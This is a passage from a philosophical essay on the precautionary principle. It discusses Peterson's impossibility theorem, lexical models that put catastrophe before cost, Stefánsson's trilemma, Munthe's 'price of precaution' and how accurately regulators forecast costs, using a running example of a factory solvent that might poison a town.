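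- Archimedes: if a nonfatal outcome becomes more likely relative to a better nonfatal outcome, some non-negligible fall in the likelihood of a fatal outcome makes up for this exactly.
- Dominance: if one act has outcomes at least as good as another's in every possible state of the world, people do not prefer the other act.
- Total order: people can rank any two acts, and their rankings do not go round in a circle.

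Archimedes is the premise that allows trade-offs. Suppose the factory can choose between two production schedules. Each can lead to a good year worth $30 million, an ordinary year worth nothing, or a poisoning that costs $300 million. The busy schedule has a 50% chance of a good year, a 48% chance of an ordinary year and a 2% chance of a poisoning. For the slow schedule, the chances are 40%, 59% and 1%. Both have an expected value of $9 million, so the slow schedule's lower risk of poisoning exactly offsets its smaller chance of a good year.

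Someone who accepts this trade-off will be indifferent between the schedules. But the busy schedule is twice as likely to poison the town. If that counts as sufficiently more likely, the precaution premise requires her to prefer the slow one, which contradicts her indifference. Peterson considered the other three premises reasonable, so he rejected the precaution premise. In his view, people can still use the precautionary principle to guide their beliefs or set general conditions on decision-making, but not to choose an act.

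The theorem matters most for a rule that ranks precautions by cost when those precautions leave different risks. Suppose the only options were a $4 million filter that left a 5% chance of poisoning and a $9 million filter that left a 2% chance. If the difference in risk is large enough, the precaution premise favors the $9 million filter, and would still favor it at $90 million. A council that chose the $4 million filter to save money would be making the kind of trade-off that Archimedes permits and the precaution premise forbids.

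Steel's efficiency requirement would often lead to this conflict under the cheapest-measure reading. The fixed-target reading mostly avoids it, because we then use cost only to choose among precautions that give enough protection. The conflict can still arise if two precautions both reach the target but one leaves a noticeably higher chance of catastrophe.

### Replies to the theorem

Steel objects to the word "exactly". If the council knows only that a good year is "fairly likely" and a poisoning "unlikely", it can't work out which change in one would exactly offset a change in the other. Steel writes that "there is no non-arbitrary way to answer such a question". The two schedules balanced only because the example included percentages and dollar values, which Peterson's setting lacks.

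Boyer-Kassem doubts that this reply is enough, although he also rejects the theorem. Peterson's proof requires only that an exact balance exists in principle, not that the council can find it. A better-informed person might have finer estimates of the same likelihoods, and the balance could exist under those. Steel would therefore have to deny that finer estimates make sense even in theory. Boyer-Kassem thinks this denial may be right in some cases but not in many of the interesting ones.

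His own main reply is that nobody who accepts the precautionary principle has any reason to accept Archimedes. Calling an outcome fatal means that ordinary benefits can't make up for it, and Archimedes implies that they can. In a second article, *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent* (2017), he notes that Peterson later acknowledged this conflict. So the theorem shows where the precautionary principle departs from cost-benefit analysis, and rejecting trade-offs with catastrophe is not self-contradictory.

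Boyer-Kassem also attacks the precaution premise, because Peterson's formal version compares only the most likely fatal outcome of each act. In his example, a team must repair a leak at a nuclear plant in one of two ways. The first way kills the team in one scenario, which has a 10% probability. The second kills it in five scenarios, each with a 4% probability. Peterson's premise favors the second way because 4% is less than 10%, even though the second way's total chance of death is 20%. If the five scenarios are merged into one, the premise favors the first way instead. Peterson answered that the merged description is better, but according to Boyer-Kassem he did not explain why.

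Rush Stewart (2025), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, shows that the conflict does not depend on an exact balance, and calls the focus on precise offsetting "something of a red herring". Stewart drops dominance and total order and replaces Archimedes with a much weaker condition, which is also weaker than an earlier revision by Orri Stefánsson. The new condition requires only one pair of acts with the same possible outcomes, one of which is catastrophic, where a person may choose the act that is sufficiently more likely to end in catastrophe. This still contradicts a version of the precaution premise, even if people can't compare some likelihoods or values at all.

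His result seems to defeat Steel's reply, because the factory's owner no longer needs two schedules of exactly equal value, only some gain large enough to make the busier schedule permissible. Stewart's version also covers acts with only one catastrophic outcome each, so the repair team example does not affect it. Boyer-Kassem's main reply survives, but a defender of precaution who uses it must now say that no gain, however large, could justify the riskier act in such a pair. Many people who accept the precautionary principle for solvents and climate change would probably hesitate to say that.

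Steel could instead deny that his account implies the precaution premise. That premise ranks acts by how likely they are to end in catastrophe, whereas his knowledge condition requires only a plausible mechanism for catastrophe. This would avoid the contradiction. But both the $4 million filter and the $9 million filter leave a plausible way for the town to be poisoned, so the knowledge condition gives the council no reason to pay more for the filter that makes poisoning less likely.

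## The lexical view that catastrophe comes before cost

Steel does not avoid the problem this way. Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, reports that Steel accepts the precaution premise as a consequence of his own account. Steel therefore needs a reason to prefer the safer $9 million filter to the $4 million one.

One rule that supplies a reason is to choose the option with the lowest probability of catastrophe and compare costs only when options tie. Philosophers call such a ranking lexical, after the way a dictionary orders words, comparing second letters only when the first letters match. In 2021 Paul Bartha and Tyler DesRoches proposed the rule as a model of the precautionary principle, and Steel later adopted it in work with Bartha. Under this rule the town should buy the $9 million filter.

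### The trouble with ignoring small risks

Most defenders of precaution have wanted a less absolute view, which allows some trade-offs between catastrophic risk and ordinary benefits and ignores risks that are small enough. Stefánsson proved that two natural versions of this view have problems.

Suppose the council ignores any difference in risk of less than one percentage point. The factory asks to raise its output in twenty steps. Each step adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of poisoning and brings in a large profit, so the council prefers each step to the one before. But the twentieth step is two percentage points riskier than the starting level, so the council also prefers the starting level to the twentieth step, which makes its preferences circular.

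The council could instead avoid the circle by ignoring any catastrophic risk below a fixed threshold, say 1%. But suppose that three chemicals each carry a 0.4% risk of catastrophe and don't interact. The council would approve each one separately but reject the set, because together they carry a risk of about 1.2%. Stefánsson points out that a regulator in this position can't safely assess chemicals one at a time as farmers apply to use them. She would have to consider together all the chemicals that anyone will ever ask her to approve.

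These results apply only where people can say that some outcomes are more likely than others, though they don't need exact probabilities. Steel told Stefánsson that he thinks they show which principles of standard decision theory a defender of precaution must reject. The lexical model allows no trade-offs between catastrophic risk and ordinary benefits, so the council would refuse the factory's first step, and each of the three chemicals, if the alternative carried no risk of catastrophe.

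### Two scales of value

In *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, Stefánsson (2024) criticizes this model, which assigns each outcome two values. The first, u₁, is −1 if the outcome is catastrophic and 0 if it is not. The second, u₂, measures the outcome's ordinary costs and benefits.

The decision-maker then calculates an expected value on each scale. If the possible states of the world are s₁ to sₙ, and p(s₁ | A) is the probability of the first state when she chooses option A, the two expected values are:

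EU₁(A) = p(s₁ | A) × u₁(A, s₁) + … + p(sₙ | A) × u₁(A, sₙ)

EU₂(A) = p(s₁ | A) × u₂(A, s₁) + … + p(sₙ | A) × u₂(A, sₙ)

She should choose B over A in either of two cases:

- EU₁(B) is greater than EU₁(A).
- EU₁(B) equals EU₁(A), and EU₂(B) is greater than EU₂(A).

Because u₁ can only be −1 or 0, EU₁ is the negative of the probability of catastrophe. So she should choose the option with the lower probability of catastrophe. If the probabilities are the same, she should choose the option with the better balance of ordinary costs and benefits.

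Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne (2023) explain in *Reasonable precaution or unjust discrimination?* that decision-makers using the model judge for themselves which outcomes are catastrophic, and that an economic collapse could be one of them. The model therefore does not put health or the environment ahead of money in general. Someone who thinks none of the possible outcomes is catastrophic gives them all a u₁ of 0, and under the rule, she should then maximize ordinary expected utility.

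The model keeps every axiom of expected utility theory except continuity. Suppose someone prefers a good outcome to a middling one and the middling one to a bad one. Continuity requires some gamble between the good and the bad outcome that she likes exactly as much as the middling one. Under the lexical rule, no such gamble exists if only the bad outcome is catastrophic. She would choose the middling outcome over even a 99.9999% chance of the good one, because the gamble adds a small chance of catastrophe. The model therefore violates Peterson's Archimedes premise, so his theorem does not show that the model is incoherent.

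### Cost as a tie-breaker

Suppose the council with the solvent problem regards any poisoning of the town as a catastrophe. Let c be the probability that the common route is real and r the probability that the rare route is. If the council does nothing, EU₁ is −(c + r). With the $4 million filter it is −r, and with the $10 million substitute it is 0. The council therefore chooses the substitute if r is above zero, however small. The extra $6 million appears only in EU₂, which the council never needs to calculate, so it would make the same choice if the substitute cost $200 million.

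The price matters only if it is catastrophic. If paying for the substitute would force the town to close its hospital and the council regarded that as a catastrophe, the substitute's EU₁ would be −1 and the filter would be better. Manson's complaint that Steel leaves "catastrophe" undefined therefore becomes more pressing, because even the smallest gain in safety outweighs a price just short of catastrophic, but a slightly higher price can rule the substitute out.

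The council does use cost to choose between two substitutes that both remove the whole danger, one at $10 million and the other at $25 million. Both have an EU₁ of 0, so the council compares their EU₂ and buys the $10 million one.

On the cheapest-measure reading of Steel's efficiency requirement, by contrast, the council chooses the filter because it is the least costly of all the consistent precautions. The fixed-target reading is closer to the lexical rule, since the council compares costs only after it has decided how much safety it needs. In effect, the lexical rule always sets that target at the lowest probability of catastrophe that any option can achieve. The table shows what the council would choose in four cases, assuming that the fixed target is to block every plausible route.

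| Options | Cheapest-measure reading | Fixed-target reading | Lexical rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter at $4 million, substitute at $10 million | Filter | Substitute | Substitute |
| Filter at $4 million, substitute at $200 million | Filter | Substitute | Substitute |
| Two equally safe substitutes at $10 million and $25 million | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| Substitute at $10 million with a barely conceivable danger, substitute at $25 million with none | $10 million | $10 million | $25 million |

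As the last row shows, if the council applied the lexical rule strictly, it would almost never get to compare costs, because two real precautions hardly ever leave exactly the same probability of catastrophe. Stefánsson quotes a partial answer from Steel and Bartha (2023), in *Trade‐offs and the precautionary principle*, which is that models simplify reality and often leave out events that are possible but unlikely. If the council leaves the barely conceivable danger out of its model, the two substitutes tie and it can save $15 million. But whoever decides what to leave out is then choosing a level of protection, much as the council did when it set a safety target.

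The lexical rule does improve on Steel's consistency test in one respect. If the substitute might damage the liver too, the council can compare the two dangers instead of automatically ruling the substitute out. It should prefer the substitute to doing nothing if the substitute is less likely to cause poisoning than the original solvent is.

### When the rule needs numbers

The council could rank its options without knowing c or r because each option was catastrophic in fewer states than the last. Doing nothing leads to poisoning if either route is real, the filter leads to poisoning only if the rare route is real, and the substitute doesn't lead to poisoning in either case. When one option's catastrophic states are a subset of another's, its probability of catastrophe can't be higher, and it is lower if the states it makes safe have any probability.

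This shortcut assumes that choosing one option over another doesn't change how likely the states are. If the filter slowed the flow of wastewater so that more solvent soaked into the ground, it would make the rare route more likely. The council could then no longer be sure that the filter was safer than doing nothing.

Suppose the council could also line the ground beneath the factory, which would block the rare route and leave the common one open. The filter and the lining would each allow a catastrophe in some state where the other would prevent it, so neither's set of catastrophic states is a subset of the other's. To choose between them, the council has to know which route is more likely, but it does not need a numerical probability for either.

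Other comparisons require more information about the probabilities. A treatment might block both routes but fail one time in five. The probability of poisoning would then be 0.2 × (c + r), compared with r for the filter. The treatment is safer if 0.2c + 0.2r is less than r, which is true when r is more than a quarter of c. So the council has to judge roughly how many times more likely one route is than the other. If geologists can't agree on that, the council can't use the lexical rule to choose, even though it has set cost aside.

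Bartha and DesRoches extended their model to imprecise probabilities and to cases where people can only rank likelihoods, but they do not believe any version of the precautionary principle applies generally to decisions under ignorance. The rule still favors the substitute over the filter when the council knows only that the rare route is possible. It would not help the council choose between the filter and the lining if the council knew nothing about the relative likelihood of the routes.

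### Several catastrophes at once

A government usually faces more than one possible catastrophe and has a limited budget. Critics have argued that the precautionary principle can't explain how to divide the money. In response, Steel and Bartha proved results about which division maximizes lexical utility under different assumptions.

According to Stefánsson's summary of Steel and Bartha, what the government should minimize depends on whether anything that happens after the first catastrophe still matters. If several equally bad catastrophes can occur together, the government should minimize the expected number of them. After a "terminal" catastrophe, such as human extinction, it makes no difference what else happens, so the government should minimize the probability that one occurs.

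These two aims can conflict. Suppose that under one budget, two catastrophes have a 10% chance of happening together and otherwise neither happens. Under another budget, each has an 8% chance and they never happen together. The expected number of catastrophes is 0.2 under the first budget and 0.16 under the second, so the second is better if the catastrophes are ordinary. But the chance of at least one is 10% under the first budget and 16% under the second, so the government should choose the first if the catastrophes are terminal.

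Steel and Bartha also argue that the rule can recommend balancing spending between disaster prevention and other concerns, even though it lets no ordinary benefit outweigh any increase in the probability of catastrophe. One possible explanation is that the rule concerns the risk of catastrophe over the long run. A town that spent everything on clean water and let its roads, schools and clinics decay might be less able to deal with the next threat. But the rule would then justify spending on schools only because it helps prevent catastrophe, not because education is worth having.

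Some catastrophes also seem worse than others, or bad in different ways. Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne add another scale to the model for these cases. In their main example, a health authority decides whether to accept blood from men who have sex with men, given that tests can't detect a recent HIV infection. If infecting a patient is the only catastrophe, the authority should exclude these donors whenever the probability of an undetected infection is above zero.

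But people may regard the discrimination as a catastrophe too. Someone who ranks discrimination as categorically worse than infection would accept the blood, and someone with the opposite ranking would refuse it. A third person might allow trade-offs between the two. If she gives infection a value of −1 and discrimination −α, she should exclude the donors only if the probability of infection is greater than α, so she needs numbers again.

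### A working approximation

Stefánsson finds it very hard to believe that no amount of ordinary welfare could outweigh even the slightest chance of a public health catastrophe. Bartha and DesRoches don't need to claim that none could, because their defense of the lexical model is partly pragmatic. People sometimes have to act when the probabilities and values are too indeterminate for a standard calculation. In other cases, someone who accepts trade-offs would make the same choice as someone who doesn't, whichever realistic estimates they used. Steel and Bartha likewise argue that the model can be a good enough approximation and will probably work better in practice than one that needs precise probabilities.

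The solvent example shows when the approximation is good. The substitute is worth its extra $6 million if the rare route has a probability above 2%. If informed estimates run from 5% to 30%, a cost-benefit analyst would choose the substitute on any of them, so the council loses nothing by ignoring the price. If the substitute cost $200 million, however, the break-even probability would be about 65%. The analyst would reject it on every estimate, and the lexical rule would be a bad approximation to any view that permits trade-offs.

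The council needs at least a rough lower bound on the probability to know which situation it is in, and break-even analysis requires the same bound. Without one, the council can use the rule only as a default. Steel's evidence that governments have usually responded to environmental threats too late gives some reason to prefer a cautious default, but hardly enough to justify caution regardless of cost.

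### Stefánsson's trilemma

Many harms come in degrees, so someone has to decide where catastrophe begins. In Stefánsson's example, a government early in the Covid-19 pandemic regards x additional intensive care patients as a catastrophe. Its health experts agree that without a lockdown, there will be at most x − 1. The government is about to decide against a lockdown because the economic gain seems worth the harm.

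Then another health expert, known as a contrarian, predicts x patients. Everyone trusts him least, but there is some chance he is right. Because of a possible difference of one patient, the lexical rule now requires a lockdown, and no economic gain, however large, could justify staying open.

A defender could reply that the hospitals may have exactly x − 1 beds, so one more patient would force doctors to decide whom to treat. Stefánsson accepts that this would be tragic. But only one person would go without care, and he doesn't see how that could justify treating the two predictions so differently.

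The government could avoid this sensitivity by treating the threshold as vague, so that one patient never makes the difference between an acceptable outcome and a catastrophe. If it then compared a series of policies, each adding one patient and an economic gain large enough to make up for it, it would prefer each policy to the one before. But the final policy would clearly be catastrophic, so the government would prefer the first to the final one, and its choices would form a cycle much like the factory's twenty steps.

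A defender of the lexical model could try to break the cycle by treating the choice between some neighboring policies as indeterminate. If a decision-maker may then choose either policy, cycles are still possible. If they may choose neither, they are paralyzed whenever those are the only two options. Stefánsson concludes that the lexical model leads to extreme sensitivity, cycles or paralysis.

Some catastrophes, such as human extinction, may not come in degrees, but Stefánsson finds a similar problem with their probabilities. Before the physics laboratory CERN started the Large Hadron Collider in 2008, a few critics warned that it might create a black hole and destroy humanity. CERN's safety review found no danger, and Stefánsson thinks it was right to go ahead. But he doubts that anyone could be absolutely certain it was safe, and under the lexical rule even the smallest chance of extinction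 would have ruled out the experiment if abandoning it carried no such chance.

CERN could have ignored risks below some tiny probability. But one more dissenting professor might then have raised its estimate just above that threshold, and no scientific benefit could have justified continuing. A vague threshold would lead back to cycles or paralysis. Stefánsson finds this version of the trilemma less troubling, and suspects that Bartha, DesRoches and Steel would accept that the smallest such risk can be decisive.

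He also concedes that his examples depend on unrealistically exact predictions and a convenient series of options, so the lexical model might still produce better decisions in practice than its rivals. He may be conceding too much, because when companies ask a regulator every year for a slightly higher limit, the regulator faces a series of options much like his.

### Other ways to limit the priority of catastrophe

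The philosopher Martin Smith has proposed ignoring risks that are sufficiently abnormal, whatever their probability. Stefánsson replies that the threshold for abnormality would be precise enough to cause the same sensitivity. Smith's *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory* responds to three objections from a separate article by Stefánsson and Björn Lundgren, and suggests ways to modify the theory.

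Stewart explores the more radical change of reversing the lexical order. The council would first weigh trade-offs using every probability estimate it considers permissible, and keep any option that has the best expected value on at least one of them. It would then choose among the remaining options by a more cautious rule, such as comparing their worst outcomes.

Suppose the common route has a probability of 20% and estimates for the rare route run from 0.1% to 10%. The filter is best at the low end of the range and the $10 million substitute is best at the high end, so both pass the first stage. The cautious rule then selects the substitute, because its worst outcome is a loss of $10 million, while the filter's is a loss of $304 million. If the substitute cost $200 million instead, the filter would be best on every estimate, so only the filter would pass the first stage and the cautious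 rule would not be needed.

Under this order, a very high price can rule out a precaution before caution affects the choice. But this depends on the range of estimates. If the council knew so little that it had to allow every probability from 0 to 100% for each route, the $200 million substitute would also pass the first stage, and a rule based only on worst outcomes would then select it.

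## Munthe's view and the price of precaution

Most people would call $200 million too much to pay for the substitute solvent unless the danger was fairly likely. But if nothing cheaper blocks both routes, neither Steel's efficiency requirement nor the lexical rule, which puts catastrophe before cost, gives the council a reason to refuse. The philosopher Christian Munthe thinks the reason has to come from ethics. He calls what people give up to gain safety the price of precaution, and he wrote a book about how high it may go, *The Price of Precaution and the Ethics of Risk* (2011). He restated the argument in *Precaution and Ethics* (2017), a report for a Swiss federal committee on biotechnology.

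One of Munthe's examples is a genetically modified crop that would need none of the toxins and artificial fertilizers of current farming. The crop might eventually alter the ecosystem and do people and animals very serious harm, and scientists consider this probable enough to take seriously. Waiting for better evidence, though it seems cautious, lets current farming go on damaging the environment. Scientists can always refine their evidence a little further, so a strict enough demand for evidence would let the damage continue forever. Munthe calls this "moral lunacy". He finds it just as preposterous to plant the crop on a large scale with no precautions at all.

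### What efficiency leaves open

The efficiency requirement doesn't help the council choose a version of the principle. Munthe points out in his review essay on Steel's book that this matters because versions with different harm and knowledge conditions can all recommend efficient precautions and still set very different prices for precaution.

Suppose some of the factory's solvent has already settled in the riverbed, where traces of it might give people headaches. Dredging the riverbed would cost $90 million. The liver damage that toxicologists fear from larger amounts is serious but never fatal. If the council aims to prevent deaths, it needs no precaution and spends nothing. If it aims to prevent serious harm to health, it buys the $10 million substitute. If it aims to prevent any harm to health, it pays $100 million for the substitute and the dredging. The council meets the efficiency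 requirement in all three cases, because it has found the cheapest way to reach each target.

Steel would probably answer that the circumstances help the council choose, since he writes that the particulars of each application bear on how to fill in the blanks. The Meta-Precautionary Principle also rules out demanding proof of liver damage, and consistency rules out acting on bare possibilities.

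This answers about half of Munthe's objection. The council can no longer freely choose its knowledge condition, but it can still adopt any of the three targets. With any of them, it can avoid being paralyzed by uncertainty, and it can apply the target consistently as long as the dredging doesn't give anyone a headache.

In a footnote, Steel also separates what the principle recommends from whether people should follow it in a given context. He could therefore accept that the strictest target calls for spending $100 million and add that the town need not spend it. But the council would then have to decide how much to spend without relying on the principle, and Steel's distinction gives it no rule for making that decision.

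Munthe traces the gap to Steel's reluctance to engage with ethical theory. Steel defends precaution mainly by appeal to history, and Munthe replies that Steel hasn't shown that past governments made an error worth correcting. To call their responses too slow, one needs a view about how much safety they owed people and what they should have given up to provide it. Munthe would still keep efficiency, but he thinks it could be combined with an ethics of risk, using ethics to choose the version of the precautionary principle and efficiency to choose the measure. This division seems right, provided that the ethics gives us a way to choose a version.

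### How much precaution people owe each other

In the book and in a talk, *The Price of Precaution*, Munthe uses a scale that runs from extreme precaution to an extreme lack of it. The midpoint is risk neutrality, where a risk of harm and a chance of benefit cancel out if they have the same expected size. Cost-benefit analysts reason this way. Munthe considers anything less cautious irresponsible, so in his view cost-benefit analysis gives the minimum precaution that people owe each other.

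They may owe more, because a serious harm can matter more than an equally large benefit. Munthe calls this extra importance the "weight of evil". If the council counts the harm of a poisoning double, the break-even probability for the $10 million substitute falls from 2% to 1%. If it counts the harm five times, the probability falls to 0.4%. For the $200 million substitute, it falls from about 65% to 33% and then to 13%. The price still matters at every weight, unlike under the lexical rule, and Munthe explicitly denies that any one factor can make the acceptable price infinitely large.

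Munthe argues for going beyond risk neutrality by comparing two lotteries. Each gives a person an even chance of winning or losing a sum, which is €1 in the first and €10,000 in the second. Both have an expected value of zero, but most people see a great difference between them. The example is weaker than it seems, because losing €10,000 usually hurts more than winning €10,000 helps. Even a risk-neutral analyst would therefore prefer the smaller lottery if she measured well-being instead of money. Munthe then replaces the money with moral stakes, such as breaking a minor promise to a friend or murdering him. But refraining from murder is hardly as large a gain as murder is a loss, so that lottery doesn't have an expected value of zero either.

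Munthe's more distinctive proposal is what he calls relative progressiveness. The risks of other options become harder to justify when people already have a good enough option. A well-fed country should therefore be warier of the modified crop than a hungry one. If a richer country could provide the hungry one with a safer solution, the acceptable price of precaution rises again, but the richer country should bear it.

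Munthe leaves open how much harder the risks become to justify, so his theory also permits both a high and a low price of precaution, but it gives the council reasons to raise or lower that price. The council still needs some idea of how likely the harm is, because the weight of evil applies to a risk, whose size depends partly on that likelihood. Where information is poor, Munthe adds the option of postponing the decision to learn more. He thinks there is always some reason to do this, though the drawbacks of delay can outweigh it. But the council can't know in advance what the research would reveal, so it may be no better at judging the value of the delay than at judging the original danger.

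Fischer and Ghelardi (2016), in *The Precautionary Principle, Evidence-Based Medicine, and Decision Theory in Public Health Evaluation*, give an economic reason for paying extra. A health service that funds many independent treatments can act like an insurer. Some treatments turn out better than expected and others worse, so it can approve any that fall below a fixed cost per year of healthy life. Nothing offsets a national catastrophe in this way, so they expect governments to pay more, possibly much more, to avoid one. If they are right, the acceptable price depends partly on who decides. A national government with thousands of factory towns could treat one town's poisoning as an insurer would, but that town could not.

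### What goes into the price

Munthe divides the price of precaution into the resources it uses up, the new risks and harms it brings, and the benefits people forgo while they wait or abstain. The table separates the cost of waiting from the cost of abstaining because different people may bear them.

| Part of the price | Example | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance spending | Buying the substitute and adapting the factory's machines | The factory's owner at first, then customers and workers |
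| Lost benefits | Products that the factory stops making | Customers, and people the factory would have employed |
| Delay | Another year of damage from current farming while scientists study the new crop | People and animals near the farms |
| New risks | A hospital without heating, or a substitute with side effects of its own | Patients and factory workers |

The owner may not bear the compliance spending for long. Consumers and other industries also pay if firms raise their prices, or if employment or economic activity suffers (Smart Prosperity Institute, 2015). Steel formulates efficiency only in terms of which precaution is less costly. If two precautions each cost $10 million, but the owner pays for one and the town's poorest households pay for the other through their water bills, the two rank equally under the requirement unless the council counts the distribution itself as a cost.

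In practice, regulators leave out much of the cost of precaution. Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999) report in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* that American agencies typically included equipment and running costs in their forecasts. The agencies rarely counted the government's own spending on monitoring and enforcement, and they did not count disrupted production, discouraged investment or slower innovation.

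Nobody knows how much these omissions matter. In models of the whole American economy, the long-run social cost of regulation is 30% to 50% higher than direct spending. In the steel industry, Joshi and colleagues found that a dollar of reported spending on pollution control could raise total costs by as much as $12. Morgenstern and colleagues estimated an increase of 80 cents for a set of eleven industries, which suggests that savings elsewhere in production more than made up for the hidden costs.

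### When a cost counts as a harm

To tell whether a cost rules a precaution out or only lowers its rank, the council can imagine someone proposing to impose the same cost on the town for a purpose unrelated to the solvent. If the council's version of the principle would require it to stop that proposal, the cost rules the precaution out under the consistency requirement.

Turning off the hospital's heating clearly fails this test. A $200 million bill passes if the harm condition covers only health. But if every $15 million spent on regulation leads to one death, as in the careful study that Sunstein cites, the expensive substitute would lead to about 13 deaths. Even the $10 million substitute would lead to an expected two-thirds of a death, which is hard to reconcile with a target that nobody should suffer serious damage. The council could reply that the evidence is too disputed to meet its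 knowledge condition. If the evidence does meet that condition, the council would have to loosen its target to allow a few victims, and the target would then allow a few victims of the solvent too.

The test is harder to apply when the harm condition is catastrophe. Manson complains that Steel doesn't define the term for either health or the economy. Imagining the cost as a separate proposal makes the council apply the same standard to both sides, but it doesn't establish what that standard is. A cost of $200 million is $20,000 per person if the town has 10,000 people, but only $2 per person if a country of 100 million shares it. The council therefore has to decide whose catastrophe counts before it can say whether the cost is catastrophic.

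Manson has the same complaint about "irreversible", another common harm condition. He says Steel uses the word for damage that takes a long time to recover from, and he asks how long is too long. A river might take twenty years to recover from the solvent, and a town might take just as long to recover from losing its only large employer.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner avoids most of these difficulties by limiting the cases his principle covers. His "core" precautionary principle, as Steel describes it, is a restricted form of maximin, the rule that picks the option with the least bad worst outcome. It recommends a precaution when four conditions hold:

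- Nobody knows anything about the probabilities of the possible outcomes.
- The precaution is certain to avoid catastrophe.
- The precaution costs very little.
- Every alternative may end in catastrophe.

A $10,000 valve that was sure to block both routes would be such a precaution if doing nothing were the only alternative and the poisoning counted as a catastrophe. But almost any sensible rule would recommend the valve. Even a cost-benefit analyst would buy it unless the chance of poisoning was below 1 in 30,000. Steel therefore objects that critics can fairly call the core trivial, and that it gives little guidance when its conditions don't hold. Gardiner hoped to extend the core to harder cases. The council would need guidance if the valve cost $10 million, but Gardiner's third condition would probably fail at that price.

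### How well regulators forecast costs

Using cost to make the final choice among precautions is easier to defend if people know costs much better than they know harms. Harrington and colleagues compared regulators' cost forecasts with what the regulations later cost. They searched the literature, consulted more than 50 experts and found 25 rules with both an agency forecast and a fairly detailed later study. Most were American federal rules on the environment or workplace safety. Harrington and colleagues counted a forecast as accurate if the later figure fell within the forecast's stated error bounds or within 25% of a single estimate.

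| What the agency forecast | Accurate | Too high | Too low | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of pollution reduced | 10 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Cost per unit of reduction | 7 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| Total cost | 5 | 12 | 2 | 6 |

(The abstract gives six rules with forecasts of total cost that were too low, but in the results that is the number for cost per unit.)

Forecasts of total cost were thus too high much more often than too low. One reason is that some rules achieved less than planned. After the Occupational Safety and Health Administration set a standard for coke ovens in 1976, the industry spent far less than forecast, mainly because it did not fully comply. On the fixed-target reading of efficiency, this lower spending does not count as efficient, because the rule missed its target. In the journal version, published in 2000 under the same title, Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson also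 blame the difficulty of estimating how much pollution there would have been without a rule.

Some savings were real, because firms found better methods. In 1986, when American regulators forecast the cost of phasing out chlorofluorocarbons, no company could produce the refrigerant HFC-134a commercially. From 1991, most new American car air conditioners used it. Harrington and colleagues think the time regulators took to prepare the rule may have helped, which favors waiting. But the federal vehicle inspection program started long after its 1992 deadline and still cost substantially more than forecast.

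Errors in cost forecasts vary with the kind of measure, so the option with the lowest forecast cost may not be the cheapest. If every forecast were too high by the same proportion, the ranking would not change. But agencies overestimated the costs of seven of the eight rules that used economic incentives such as tradable permits, while forecasts for public works tend to be too low. Pickrell studied rail projects in eight American cities and found that officials had underestimated the costs of building and running them. A council that compared a charge on the solvent with a new public treatment plant might therefore pick the plant because its forecast cost was too low.

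Choosing the option with the lowest estimated cost also tends to lead to underestimating what it will cost, an error known as the winner's curse. Suppose two substitutes will each cost $10 million, and the estimate for each is equally likely to be $8 million or $12 million. The council picks the lower estimate, which will be $8 million three times out of four, so on average it expects to pay $9 million. With four such substitutes, it expects to pay $8.25 million on average. Since the actual cost is still $10 million, the council will usually go over budget even though it chose as well as it could.

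The evidence is limited. The 25 rules are only those that somebody had studied, and economists may have been keener to study incentive schemes. The comparison covers only direct costs. Even the later figures are partly hypothetical, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the rule. More than twenty years later, *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2021) still covered studies of only 13 significant rules from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA).

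Averages of the ratio of forecast to actual cost can also be misleading. If an agency forecasts $10 million for each of two rules and they cost $5 million and $15 million, the total forecast is correct, but the average ratio is 1.33, which looks like a tendency to overestimate.

Mistakes about cost would matter less if governments seldom took unnecessary precautions. As Manson describes them, relatively few of Steel's historical cases involve excessive precaution. This supports acting on plausible threats, but counting cases doesn't measure their size, and one needless ban could cost more than several justified ones. Needless bans may also be harder to detect, because people stop gaining experience with a technology once a government bans it. The count also leaves out precautions that were necessary but too expensive. If the town buys a $25 million substitute when an equally safe one costs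 $10 million, the precaution is sensible but wastes $15 million, which is the kind of mistake the efficiency requirement is supposed to prevent.

A 1980 study by the consulting firm Putnam, Hayes and Bartlett gives the council a rough idea of how far to trust such a comparison. The EPA's forecasts of capital spending ranged from 26% below actual spending to 156% above it, so actual spending was between 0.39 and 1.35 times the forecast. With errors that large, one forecast must be about 3.5 times another before the council can be confident which option costs more. Harrington and colleagues doubt the data, and the standard is stricter than two similar substitutes would need if their forecasts erred in the same direction, as they probably would. Closing the factory for $60 million meets the standard because it costs six times as much as the $10 million substitute, but the $25 million substitute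 costs only 2.5 times as much and falls short.

Costs are still better known than many harms. Estimates of the lives that a stricter arsenic limit would save differed by a factor of more than sixteen. The council can therefore use direct costs to choose between equally protective precautions when the prices are far apart and it has checked for large costs that the forecasts omit. When the prices are close, it would do better to treat the precautions as tied and compare who would pay and what new risks each would bring.

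## How to compare protection when probabilities are missing

If two precautions protect people equally well, we can choose the cheaper one, but most precautions differ in how well they protect. The $4 million filter leaves the rare route open, and the $10 million substitute closes it. Governments face the same difficulty on a larger scale. *Precaution and proportionality in the management of global environmental change* (Iverson and Perrings, 2012) identifies disagreement about how to keep the cost of precaution in proportion to the protection it gives as a major obstacle to international precaution. Often the evidence is too limited to assign probabilities.

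Decision theorists and regulators have several methods for making the comparison without probabilities, though a cost-benefit analyst would conclude that nobody can make it. These methods sometimes lead to different choices for the town because each replaces the missing probabilities with something different.

### Dominance

One option dominates another if it is at least as good in every possible state of the world and better in at least one. The substitute dominates closing the factory. It costs $10 million whether the danger comes by the common route, by the rare route or not at all, while closure costs $60 million in each case and leaves hospital patients without heat. Because closure is worse on both counts, the council can reject it without knowing how likely any state is or putting a price on the patients' health.

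Neither the filter nor the substitute dominates the other. The filter is $6 million better than the substitute if the common route is real or if there is no poisoning, but $294 million worse if the rare route is real.

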